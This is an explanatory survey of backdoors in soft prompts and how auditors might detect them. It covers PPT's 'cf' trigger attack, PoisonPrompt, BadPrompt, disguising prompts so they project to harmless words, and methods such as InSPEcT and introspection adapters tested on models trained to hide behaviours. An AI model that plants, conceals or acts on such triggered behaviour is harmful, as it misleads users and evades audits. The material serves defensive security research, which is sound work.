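# Detecting backdoors hidden in shared or third-party soft prompts

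## Soft prompts, backdoors and what an audit must find

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that adapts a large pretrained model to one task. The vectors go in front of the model's input, and the model's weights do not change. Soft prompts are small files that work with models anyone can download, so companies can easily sell them and strangers can easily post them. Whoever trains the prompt decides what it does. Since 2022, researchers have shown that a prompt can contain a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal.

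Detecting backdoors in soft prompts is a small branch of machine-learning security. It borrows from older work on backdoored models, but a soft prompt contains only a few thousand numbers, while a model contains millions or billions. Having so few numbers to inspect could make a backdoor easy to find. It could also mean that the backdoor and the prompt's intended function share the same numbers, in which case finding the backdoor does not help much in removing it.

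### How a soft prompt steers a frozen model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of this research, each embedding has 768 numbers. Someone writing an ordinary prompt can choose which rows of the table to use but cannot change the numbers in them.

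*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) removed the restriction that prompt vectors come from the embedding table. Its method, prompt tuning, puts new vectors in front of the input and sets their values by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures how wrong the model's answer is and adjusts each number slightly to make it less wrong. Training changes only these vectors, so the model itself is called the frozen model. Each learned vector is called a prompt token, though it need not match any real word. Formally, training looks for the prompt P that maximises Pr(Y | [P; X]), the probability of the correct answer Y given the prompt followed by the input X.

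For example, *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) places 20 prompt tokens before a film review and a short template after it. For the review "I would highly recommend this", BERT receives 20 learned vectors, then the embeddings of those five words, then "is" and a blank. BERT was trained largely to fill in blanks, so it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling this one. The review is classified as positive if "great" is more likely than "terrible", and as negative otherwise. The 20 vectors start out random. After they are trained on about 60,000 labelled reviews, BERT classifies about nine in ten reviews correctly.

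A prompt of 20 tokens, each made of 768 numbers, has 15,360 numbers, while BERT itself has roughly 110 million. The prompt is even smaller relative to larger models. For the largest model that Lester and colleagues tried, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, a five-token prompt has 20,480 numbers. On a standard set of language tasks, prompt tuning that model with their default of 100 tokens did as well as retraining all of its weights. A user can therefore keep one copy of a big model and swap prompts as the task changes.

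Variants of soft prompts change where an auditor has to look. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced prefix tuning, which places learned vectors at every layer of the model, not only at the input. One prefix in the paper, for turning data tables into sentences, consisted of about 250,000 numbers. The vectors at the deeper layers are not in the same space as word embeddings, so comparing them with words makes little sense.

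The counterpart of a soft prompt for image models is a visual prompt. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) describes it as a learned pattern of pixels, the same for every image, that repurposes a frozen model for a new task. Some users train a small output layer along with the prompt, an option that *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) counts as part of the method.

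Models that match pictures with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, use one part to turn the image into a vector and another to turn a description of each class into a vector. The model chooses the class whose description vector is closest to the image vector. The soft prompt comes before the class name in each description. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies medical models of this kind, which are awkward to audit because the suspect prompt is on the text side while the signal that sets off the backdoor is in the image.

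### Backdoors, and why an ordinary test misses them

Suppose an attacker wants every review that contains the meaningless word "cf" to be classified as positive. "Cf" is the trigger and "positive" is the target class. The attacker takes a set of labelled reviews, inserts "cf" into some of the negative ones, relabels those as positive, and trains the prompt on the mixture. Training rewards correct answers on ordinary reviews and the answer "positive" whenever "cf" is present. Other attackers use a sentence structure or a faint image pattern as the trigger, but the training goal has the same two parts.

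Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, counting only inputs that belong to another class. Even a prompt without a backdoor usually has an attack success rate above zero, because a model that misclassifies some negative reviews as positive will still do so when they contain "cf". Du and colleagues measured a rate of 10.5% for such a prompt on BERT. A backdoored prompt has a rate far above that level.

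A test on ordinary inputs measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker trained the prompt to keep. On a test set of 872 film reviews, Du and colleagues' poisoned prompt got two fewer right than the clean one, a difference too small for an auditor to notice, while its attack success rate was 100%. A larger test set hardly helps, because attackers pick triggers that almost never occur by chance. If the trigger "cf" appeared in one review in a million, a set of 872 would have a less than 0.1% chance of containing it. Even then, the auditor would see one wrong answer among the eighty or so that a clean prompt also produces.

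Testing every single word as a possible trigger is feasible, since BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. But three-word phrases have about 27 trillion combinations, and there is no list of sentence structures or pixel patterns to test. Researchers instead use trigger inversion, in which an optimiser searches for an input change that forces many different inputs into one class. If the optimiser finds such a change unusually easily, they treat that as evidence of a backdoor.

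### How a poisoned prompt would reach a user

Khan and colleagues describe two ways a poisoned prompt can reach a user. The user may hire a provider, hand over clean labelled data, and get back a prompt that the provider poisoned during training. Alternatively, an attacker may post a poisoned prompt in a public repository and wait for someone to download it. Du and colleagues considered the second route, using GitHub as their example, and noted that OpenPrompt, a toolkit from Tsinghua University, already let users load prompts trained by third parties.

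A customer who hired a provider still has the labelled data, and so can at least test the prompt on the right task. But the provider knows that data too, so a malicious provider can easily keep the backdoored prompt's clean accuracy high. Someone who downloads a prompt may have no labelled data at all, but the attacker had to guess what the user's inputs would look like. In both cases, the attack works only if somebody can later get the trigger into the inputs. This is not hard when the inputs are reviews or emails, which outsiders write.

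Few soft prompts are shared today. The main software for sharing them is PEFT, a library that Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, has offered since November 2022. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, part of the documentation around version 0.20.0, still covers prompt tuning and prefix tuning, but most users choose other methods. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined a sample of 20,834 model descriptions that named exactly one fine-tuning method of this kind, and found that 20,509 named LoRA, which trains small matrices that add to the model's weights. That leaves 325 for all other methods, so soft prompts make up at most 1.6% of the sample. The count is rough, and it misses prompts whose descriptions name no method.

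Other evidence supports this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates both prompt tuning and prefix tuning as "niche". IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025) announced on 19 June 2025 that IBM would withdraw prompt tuning from its AI platform. In December 2025, Tripathy's *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available* announced its removal from the software edition. Customers lose their existing prompt-tuning deployments when they upgrade.

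The prompts that people do share are small and mostly obscure. rcarey's *bloomz-560m_PROMPT_TUNING_CAUSAL_LM*, a prompt for a small multilingual language model, is a 32.9-kilobyte file, enough for eight vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Another, darren236's *protgpt2_PROMPT_TUNING_CAUSAL_LM*, showed one download in the preceding month. Sharing was more popular among hobbyists using KoboldAI, a program for writing fiction with language models, who traded soft prompts that imitate a genre or an author. ReXommendation's *Old_KoboldAI_Softprompt* preserves 50 uploaded files.

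The closest thing to mass sharing of soft prompts is in image generation. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion concepts library* lists 1,048 repositories where members of the public have posted learned embeddings for a particular object or style. These embeddings are closely related to soft prompts, and people download them from strangers without much thought.

As of December 2026, web and news searches turn up no report of a poisoned soft prompt outside research. The reported malicious uploads to Hugging Face carry conventional malware or written instructions. For example, in May 2026 a repository posing as an OpenAI privacy tool reached the top of the site's trending list. Its loading script downloaded a program that steals data from Windows machines, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026).

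The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes a much wider search in November, in which the security specialist Düzgün went through 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign Düzgün examined most closely, the attackers had appended a Windows program to the model file and hidden an instruction in the template that formats the user's messages.

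Attacks using poisoned soft prompts have been demonstrated, but none is yet known to have occurred in practice. This is weak evidence that no poisoned prompts are in circulation. Düzgün's published scanning tool inspects files and templates without running the model, so it would not detect a backdoor that consists of slightly different values in an otherwise normal list of numbers. An ordinary user would not find such a backdoor by chance either, for the reasons above. Still, so few soft prompts are in use that an attacker who wanted victims would do better to poison something more popular.

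### What the auditor holds, and what "separable" means

An auditor has the suspect prompt and the frozen model, so they can run the two together on any input, inspect the model's internal activations, and compute gradients. Khan and colleagues also assume that the defender has a small set of clean labelled examples but cannot retrain the model. Some methods assume a collection of other prompts, known to be clean or poisoned, for comparison. The auditor never has the trigger and usually doesn't know the target class, though with film reviews there are only two classes to try.

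If the job is only to accept or refuse a prompt, a detector that gives each prompt a suspicion score will do. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored item scores higher than a random clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repairing the prompt asks for more. It requires the backdoor to be separable, meaning that it lies in an identifiable part of the prompt and that someone can remove it without losing the prompt's normal function. This breaks down into three questions:

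1. Is the backdoor confined to some of the prompt tokens, or to some directions in the space of their values?
2. Can an auditor who lacks the trigger locate them?
3. Can the auditor remove them at little cost to clean accuracy?

If a backdoor is confined to tokens, 19 of the 20 vectors might perform the intended task while one carries the backdoor, so deleting that vector removes it. A backdoor confined to a direction may be spread across every vector, but always along the same unit vector v. The auditor could then replace each vector p with p − (p·v)v, which removes the part along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

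Basic prompt tuning doesn't specifically push a backdoor to mix with the prompt's ordinary task or to stay separate from it. At each step, gradient descent adds the corrections from the ordinary and triggered examples and applies the sum to the same numbers. But prompts often have spare capacity. Lester and colleagues found that going beyond 20 prompt tokens brought only marginal gains, and that their largest model performed well with a single token. A backdoor could end up in that spare capacity during training, or an attacker could put it there on purpose.

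A backdoor may be hard to locate even when it is confined to particular prompt tokens. An auditor who knows the trigger can delete each token in turn and check whether the attack success rate collapses. Without the trigger, the auditor can measure only clean accuracy, and deleting a token that carries only the backdoor has the same effect on clean accuracy as deleting a token that does nothing. The auditor then needs other evidence, such as the values of the prompt vectors, the activations they cause, or a reconstructed trigger.

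An auditor with enough clean data can discard a suspect soft prompt and train a new one, so a repair is worthwhile only if it needs less data or keeps more accuracy. Researchers who planted the trigger themselves can test a repair by measuring the attack success rate before and after. A hospital or company that doesn't know the trigger can't do this, and measuring clean accuracy won't show whether the backdoor is gone, because accuracy was fine before the repair.

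## Poisoned Prompt Tuning: a backdoor trained into a soft prompt

The film-review backdoor described above comes from Poisoned Prompt Tuning (PPT), which Du and colleagues presented as the first backdoor attack on prompt learning. The poisoned prompt file has the same size and format as a clean one.

### The training objective

Write f(x, p) for the answer the frozen model gives to text x with soft prompt p in front of it. Let y be the right answer, t the target class, and x ⊕ Δ the text with the trigger Δ inserted. Du and colleagues look for the prompt that minimises the sum of two averages:

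E_clean[ L(f(x, p), y) ] + E_poisoned[ I(f(x ⊕ Δ, p) ≠ t) ]

L measures the model's error on clean text. I equals 1 when the model fails to assign the target class to a triggered text and 0 otherwise. Both terms presumably use a smooth loss during training, since the paper describes it as supervised learning on the mixed data. The second term as written could not guide gradient descent, because a tiny change in the prompt almost never changes the number of misses.

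As the paper defines it, the training mixture keeps the original texts alongside their triggered, relabelled copies. So the prompt trains on the same negative review twice, once with the label "negative" and once, with "cf" in front, with the label "positive". The two texts differ only in "cf", so the prompt can do well on both only by making the model's answer depend on "cf". Du and colleagues call this a shortcut from the trigger to the target word.

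A prompt can create this dependence even though the model's weights and the embedding of "cf" are fixed. BERT computes a vector h at the blank, and a word w becomes more likely as the dot product E_w · h grows, where E_w is the word's embedding. If the two possible answers are "great" and "terrible", a review counts as positive when (E_great − E_terrible) · h is above zero. BERT computes h from its whole input, and its layers combine the parts of that input in complicated ways, so changing the prompt can change how far "cf" moves h towards "great".

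The backdoor therefore depends on both the prompt and the model. The prompt file need not contain anything that resembles "cf", so an auditor who inspects it without running the model may find nothing.

The two terms of the objective are also unlikely to conflict. "Cf" rarely occurs in clean text, so the first term barely constrains how the model responds to it. Other rare words work too. In Du and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the attack success rate was at least 99% with "bb", "mb", "mn" and "tq". With "cf", it was 100% whether the word was at the start, at the end or in a random place, so an auditor can't narrow the search to a few suspicious words or positions.

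### Results on eight datasets

The main experiments used the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with better training) and T5. Each prompt had 20 tokens, the trigger was "cf" at the start of the text, and there was one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Of the eight datasets, two concern sentiment in film reviews, two toxic language and two spam. In the other two, QNLI and RTE, the model judges a pair of sentences, for instance whether one answers the question in the other. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, first with a clean prompt and then with a poisoned one.

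| Dataset | Task | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment | 90.71 → 90.48 | 93.11 → 92.08 | 93.57 → 93.57 |
| IMDB | sentiment | 91.26 → 91.40 | 93.90 → 94.01 | 93.82 → 93.52 |
| OffensEval | toxicity | 83.60 → 84.76 | 83.95 → 84.42 | 79.77 → 79.77 |
| Twitter | toxicity | 94.31 → 94.35 | 94.29 → 94.29 | 94.04 → 94.22 |
| Enron | spam | 98.70 → 98.68 | 98.70 → 98.65 | 98.32 → 99.07 |
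| Lingspam | spam | 99.83 → 99.83 | 99.83 → 100.00 | 99.83 → 99.48 |
| QNLI | sentence pairs | 83.81 → 83.96 | 86.05 → 86.53 | 92.53 → 81.36 |
| RTE | sentence pairs | 54.51 → 54.15 | 62.81 → 65.34 | 76.53 → 70.76 |

The attack success rate was above 99% in all 24 combinations. In 22 of them, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about one point at most, and sometimes accuracy rose. Du and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples act as extra training data, but the increase they cite, from 99.83% to 100% on Lingspam, is at most one more message classified correctly.

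Both exceptions involve T5 and sentence pairs. On QNLI, the poisoned prompt made about 600 more mistakes than the clean one on 5,463 test items, far too many to be due to chance. On RTE, it made 16 more mistakes on 277 items, which could partly be due to chance. Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more easily disturbed on such tasks because it writes its answer out as text, but they did not test this.

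A drop of 11 points would reveal the attack to a customer who knew what a clean prompt should score. Without that comparison, 81% on QNLI looks normal, since BERT with a clean prompt gets only 84%. The BERT result on RTE is weak evidence that the attack preserves accuracy. The clean prompt is right only 55% of the time on a two-way choice, so it had little accuracy to lose.

### How much room a prompt has

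Three of the paper's smaller experiments bear on whether a backdoor is separable. In the simplest, Du and colleagues cut the prompt to a single token and still got a 99% attack success rate. A single BERT-sized vector of 768 numbers is therefore enough for a backdoor. Du and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for this prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that one vector can hold the backdoor and also do the intended task well.

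The paper also tests several backdoors in one 20-token prompt, each with its own target class, on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews labelled with five classes. With five backdoors, the average attack success rate was above 99% on all three models. BERT's clean accuracy fell from 49.86% to 49.36%, and RoBERTa's fell by about two points.

The paper concludes that the prompt can hold all five backdoors without damaging the original task, but this isn't true of T5, whose clean accuracy fell from 55.11% to 41.99%. Unstable training seems at least as good an explanation for this drop as the prompt running out of room. T5 lost three points with three backdoors but none with four, whereas a prompt that was filling up should get steadily worse.

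Finally, Du and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned examples. Adding about 300 poisoned reviews to the 60,000 clean ones still produced a strong backdoor, but with fewer than that, the attack soon began to fail. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, first for a 20-token prompt and then for a 50-token one.

| Poisoned reviews added | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 60 | 16.9 / 18.2 | 12.8 / 11.2 | 11.4 / 15.7 |
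| about 120 | 55.8 / 71.7 | 11.4 / 81.5 | 71.9 / 93.1 |
| about 180 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 21.3 / 69.6 | 99.2 / 98.1 |

With 60 poisoned reviews, the rates are not far above those of a clean prompt. The training signal is too weak, since the same 20 tokens have room for the backdoor and hold it easily when there are more poisoned examples. A malicious provider controls the training data and can add more, so the need for more poisoned examples protects only against someone who slips a few into another person's dataset.

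Du and colleagues infer from the 50-token prompts' advantage that longer prompts have more redundancy in which to build a backdoor. That may be right, and with 120 poisoned reviews the longer prompt did better on every model. But the figures are noisy. RoBERTa's 50-token prompt did worse with 180 poisoned reviews than with 120, and with 180 the longer prompt had no advantage on BERT or T5. Longer prompts may also do better just because they are easier to train.

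None of this shows which tokens in a 20-token prompt carry the backdoor. As a simplification, suppose that when the trigger is present, each token i adds an amount c_i to the score for "great", and the attack works if c_1 + … + c_20 exceeds some threshold. One token could supply the whole amount, or all 20 could supply equal shares, with the same attack success rate. Deleting the right token would destroy the backdoor in the first case, but in the second it would remove only a twentieth of the effect, and the attack would probably still work. The one-token experiment shows that a single token can carry the whole backdoor, but not that gradient descent produces this result when 20 tokens are available.

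PPT's objective has no term that favours either confining the backdoor to a few tokens or spreading it across the prompt. An attacker can add one, and *TrojFST* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which also calls its attack TrojFSP, deliberately confined a backdoor to one token. Deleting each token in turn would show where the backdoor lies in an ordinary poisoned prompt, but Du and colleagues report no such test. The test would not help with a one-token prompt, because the same vector carries both the task and the backdoor. If the two can be separated there at all, it must be along a direction within that vector.

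### Prompts used on other data

Du and colleagues tested how a publicly posted prompt would perform on another user's text by training poisoned prompts on one dataset and evaluating them on another with the same frozen model. Prompts trained on toxic tweets transferred well to OffensEval, the other toxicity dataset, with clean accuracy between 80% and 83% and attack success of at least 99.8% on all three models.

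Results were more mixed when Du and colleagues moved prompts from SST-2 to IMDB film reviews. The attack success rate was 97.6% on T5 and 73.1% on BERT, but only 31.1% on RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa still classified 83.6% of clean reviews correctly. The backdoor had become unreliable on RoBERTa but still had some effect, since a clean RoBERTa prompt trained on IMDB has a rate of 4.4%.

The paper doesn't explain the failure. Text length is a plausible cause, since SST-2 consists of short snippets and IMDB of whole reviews, often hundreds of words long, in which a single "cf" may have less influence. But length alone doesn't prevent the attack from working, because a RoBERTa prompt poisoned on IMDB reached 99.4% there.

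It is unclear how well the backdoor transfers to unrelated tasks. Prompts trained on SST-2 and tested on spam and toxicity data had attack success rates between 83% and 100%, but their clean accuracy was mostly between 18% and 43%, worse than random guessing. A prompt this inaccurate misclassifies many inputs even without a trigger, and each error in favour of the target class counts as an attack success. The paper doesn't report the same rate for clean prompts in these tests, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. Few users would keep a prompt that is wrong on most of their inputs.

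Du and colleagues conclude that the trigger works in any meaningful text, whatever the task, but the RoBERTa result contradicts this as a general claim. Where it does hold, it helps the auditor as well as the attacker, because an auditor without the original training data could search for the trigger using similar text. A search that finds nothing on unfamiliar text would still be poor evidence that the prompt is clean.

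### Larger models

In *PoisonPrompt*, Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) ran a similar attack on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model about 60 times the size of base BERT. They used six datasets and soft prompts of 10 to 32 tokens, and poisoned 5% of the training data. One of their two soft-prompt methods, P-Tuning v2, puts learned vectors at every layer, as prefix tuning does.

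PoisonPrompt differs from PPT in both its trigger and its target. Du and colleagues fixed PPT's trigger in advance, whereas Yao and colleagues optimised PoisonPrompt's along with the prompt, so an auditor can't assume that it is a rare word like "cf". When the trigger is present, PoisonPrompt makes the model fill the blank with a word from a separate list. That list excludes the normal answers and is drawn from words that were already likely model outputs in that position. An auditor who looks only for changes from one normal answer to another could miss the backdoor.

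The attack success rate was above 90% throughout. For LLaMA-7B on MNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, it was 100% with both kinds of soft prompt, compared with 93.2% with a prompt made of real words. Yao and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy modest because it stayed under 10%. That is generous, since PPT usually lowered accuracy by a point or less, and a customer with a good benchmark would notice a loss near 10%.

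Both papers mostly concern classification, but soft prompts can also steer text generation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack on prefix tuning for summarising and completing text, tested on T5-small and GPT-2. Poisoning between 1% and 10% of the data was enough to produce lasting malicious behaviour, and standard filters failed to detect the poisoned samples. Even a good filter would not help someone who downloads a finished prompt without its training data.

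These models are all old now. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no re-run of PPT or PoisonPrompt on a current language model, which is only weak evidence that nobody has done one. Recent work does cover LoRA, a far more popular kind of small add-on. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors into LoRA files, and disputes the assumption that having few parameters keeps an add-on safe. This makes it more likely that soft prompts for current models are vulnerable too, but the result may not carry over, because LoRA modifies the model's weights and a soft prompt doesn't.

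### Why BadPrompt is a different audit problem

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) also set out to attack soft prompts in *BadPrompt*, and later papers often list their work alongside PPT. Their training objective looks much the same as PPT's, with one term for clean examples and one for triggered ones. However, PPT trains only the prompt, while BadPrompt also trains the language model's weights, so the victim downloads a modified version of the clean public model the attacker started from.

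This freedom to alter the model's weights helps a great deal when data are scarce. With RoBERTa-large and only 16 training examples per class, BadPrompt reached 92.0% clean accuracy and 97.1% attack success on SST-2. Zheng and colleagues later ran it with the same number of examples but froze the model, and got 68.0% and 86.1%. PPT did slightly better under those conditions, at 70.5% and 90.1%, but a clean prompt scored 78.1%, so both attacks noticeably reduced accuracy. Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and had little incentive to get the best results from the older ones. Still, the 24-point drop in BadPrompt's clean accuracy suggests that its earlier performance depended heavily on the altered weights.

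An auditor who receives a BadPrompt model can compare its weights with the public original. Any difference proves that someone changed the model, but not that the change is malicious, since honest fine-tuning also changes weights. The auditor can then study the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that an auditor can read a trigger from such weights. Its running example is a small language model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". Zheng and colleagues also point out that attacks like BadPrompt are vulnerable to detectors built for backdoored models.

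Discarding the soft prompt is certain to remove a PPT backdoor, because PPT leaves the model's weights unchanged. Cleaning or replacing the prompt may not remove a BadPrompt backdoor, because part or all of it may be in the weights. With PPT, comparing the frozen model with the original won't reveal the backdoor, since the two are identical. The prompt has no clean original to compare with, because its vectors started as random numbers and training changed them all, so an auditor has to judge the vectors as they are.

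## Reading a soft prompt as words

An auditor can try to read a soft prompt as words by using the frozen model's embedding table, which gives every word a vector. In nearest-word projection, the auditor replaces each prompt token with the word whose vector matches it best. This takes less computation than almost any other inspection because it doesn't require running the model.

### Nearest-word projection

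To project a prompt token, the auditor computes its dot product with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and picks the word with the highest result. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, and the vocabulary had three words: "great" at (2, 0), "awful" at (−2, 0) and "table" at (0, 2). For a prompt token at (1, 0.3), the dot product is 2 with "great", −2 with "awful" and 0.6 with "table", so the auditor reads the token as "great". Repeating this for every token turns a 20-token prompt into a string of 20 words.

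A token at (5, 4.9) also reads as "great", by 10 to 9.8, and so does one at (1, −50). Every point (x, y) with x above zero and y below x gets the same reading, though a model need not respond to them all alike. The projection loses far more information with real embeddings. Choosing one of BERT's 30,000 words takes about 15 bits, while storing 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes 24,576. Many of those bits may not matter to the model, but the projection has no way to keep the ones that do.

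### A working prompt can read as almost anything

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, measured how misleading the words can be. They chose 62 texts unrelated to the tasks they were testing: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. They then trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, to do a classification task well while projecting to one of these texts. To do this, they added a term to the training objective that rewards closeness to the chosen words. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without this term.

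The table gives averages over the 62 texts and three training runs, in percent.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, disguised prompt | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | sentiment, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | news topic | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj | subjective or objective text | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
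| TREC | type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The disguise lowered accuracy by at most two points. An overlap of 94% or more generally means that one word is wrong. TREC had the worst results on both measures, perhaps because it is hard to train a good prompt for it at all.

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, though it projected word for word to an instruction about drawing a conclusion from two facts. Another read as a line of code that keeps a number within a range, yet it rated film reviews about as well as an ordinary prompt. When the projection didn't fully match the intended text, the wrong words sometimes revealed the task. One prompt for film reviews should have ended in "passive sheep" but came out as "terrible sheep". An auditor might learn something from such an error, but other prompts matched their texts exactly.

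Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that correctly describe the task. Prompts with these texts lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts with unrelated texts. If the words had much to do with what a prompt does, the prompts with correct descriptions should have lost less.

The paper's explanation has two parts. First, as in the toy example, each word corresponds to a whole region of vectors, so a prompt token can move a long way and still read as the same word. Second, a deep model can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so even a narrow region contains vectors that do very different things. If the second part is right, disguising a prompt should reduce performance less on bigger models. This held on SST-2, where the loss fell from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% on the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Very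 short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%, but most of the poisoned prompts described so far have 10 or more.

An auditor can't tell whether a soft prompt is harmful from the words it projects to. A poisoned prompt can project to harmless-looking words, and ordinary training also produces prompts that project to seemingly irrelevant ones. If anything, a fluent, reassuring sentence is a reason to ask how the prompt was made, though an honest developer could have started training from that sentence. The prompt's numerical values may still be useful evidence, because a classifier trained on known clean and poisoned prompts could use differences that the projection discards.

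Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers its benign projection, while the prompt discriminates against a minority group. They didn't train such a prompt, or one with a backdoor. A disguised backdoored prompt would have to perform its task, respond to the trigger and project to benign text. The experiments don't show whether one prompt can do all three with little loss in task performance. It probably can, given that Du and colleagues fitted a working backdoor into a single token and that the disguise reduces performance so little.

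### Letting the model describe the prompt

Khashabi and colleagues left open whether some other method could put a soft prompt into words, or whether the attempt is hopeless. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, showed that it isn't hopeless. Their method, InSPEcT, doesn't translate the prompt tokens one by one. It relies on the frozen model's own processing of the whole prompt, in four steps:

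1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the internal vector at each prompt token's position, at some chosen layer.
2. Write an ordinary text prompt that lists several descriptions of other tasks with their classes, followed by a row of placeholder "x"s, one for each prompt token.
3. Run the model on this text, but at a chosen layer replace the vectors at the "x"s with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue writing.

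If the model processes the soft prompt as something like a task description, it should continue the list with a description of that task. The method requires no additional training.

Ramati and colleagues tested this on two Meta models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with prompts of 7 to 56 tokens for the same five datasets that Khashabi and colleagues used. They left TREC out of the results because the prompts trained for it were poor. In one of the best cases, a prompt for film reviews produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", which describes the task exactly. The best descriptions named every class and scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match. Descriptions were better for longer prompts and for prompts that did their task more accurately.

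This improves on nearest-word projection, but it mostly repeats what the seller has already said the prompt does. An auditor would have to spot a backdoor as something extra in the description, and descriptions of clean prompts also contain extras. One description of the news task listed "Politics" alongside the four real topics, and some for Subj included "neutral" or "both" as a third option. The paper's measure of class coverage doesn't penalise such additions, so it can't show how often an auditor would see a false alarm.

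The paper's experiment on biased prompts comes closer to the problem of backdoors. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, certain words are known to occur unusually often with certain answers, and a model can learn to rely on them. Ramati and colleagues trained ten 14-token prompts on SNLI and saved copies during training. They then changed the text in step 2 to ask which features the task uses for each class. After training began, the responses contained more words from a published list of SNLI's misleading words and slightly fewer from two comparison groups.

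They also checked whether the prompts biased the model's predictions on examples containing these words. If 65% of the test examples containing "outside" belong to the class associated with that word, and the model assigns 70% of them to it, the bias is five percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the description contained the misleading word, and centred on zero when it didn't. The reported p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ probably overstates the certainty, because many of the data points are copies of the same ten prompts at different stages of training, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

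This result gives some reason for hope, because a learned link from "outside" to one class resembles a mild, accidental backdoor. An auditor's task is much harder, though. Ramati and colleagues knew which words to count, but someone looking for an unknown trigger has no list and would have to notice one odd word among everything else the model writes. SNLI's misleading words also occur in many ordinary examples and affect how the prompt handles them, whereas an attacker picks a trigger that ordinary examples almost never contain.

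### Whether a description could mention a dormant backdoor

InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt alone, without the trigger. The trigger's absence is a limited problem because, in LLaMA models, the internal vectors at each position don't depend on later text. The soft prompt comes before the user's text, so its vectors are the same whether or not "cf" appears. They must already contain whatever the prompt contributes to the backdoor, since the model has no other access to the prompt.

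But a soft prompt can contain information that the model doesn't put into words. The examples in step 2 all describe ordinary tasks with a list of classes, so they do little to lead the model to add that one meaningless word overrides everything else. The question about features allows such an answer more readily. Ramati and colleagues tested no backdoored prompts, so their results don't show whether "cf" would appear. A simple experiment would be to train clean and poisoned prompts on the same reviews and compare their descriptions. It would need a model that can write, which excludes BERT, but Yao and colleagues' attack already works on LLaMA-7B.

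Two later projects did test descriptions of triggered behaviour, but in models with altered weights, not in soft prompts. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 LoRA add-ons. Each makes a model bring up a hidden topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message starts with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train another LoRA add-on to make the altered model answer "What topic were you trained on?", and kept the other 100 for testing.

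The question didn't include the trigger code, yet the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average for closeness to the true topic. Without the add-on, the altered model's answers scored 1.21, and guesses based on its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The add-on did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger not used in its training. So a description can mention behaviour that is inactive when the question is asked.

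Whether this would help with a poisoned prompt is less clear. The add-on reports the topic, which corresponds to the target class, but the experiment didn't test whether it could report the trigger. Film reviews have only two classes, so an auditor would gain very little from learning the target class. Every test model also had a hidden topic, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms on clean models.

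*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a much wider range of planted behaviours, including 100 backdoors. The paper tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models each trained to hide a worrying behaviour. An AI agent with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the add-on, against 53% with the next-best tool.

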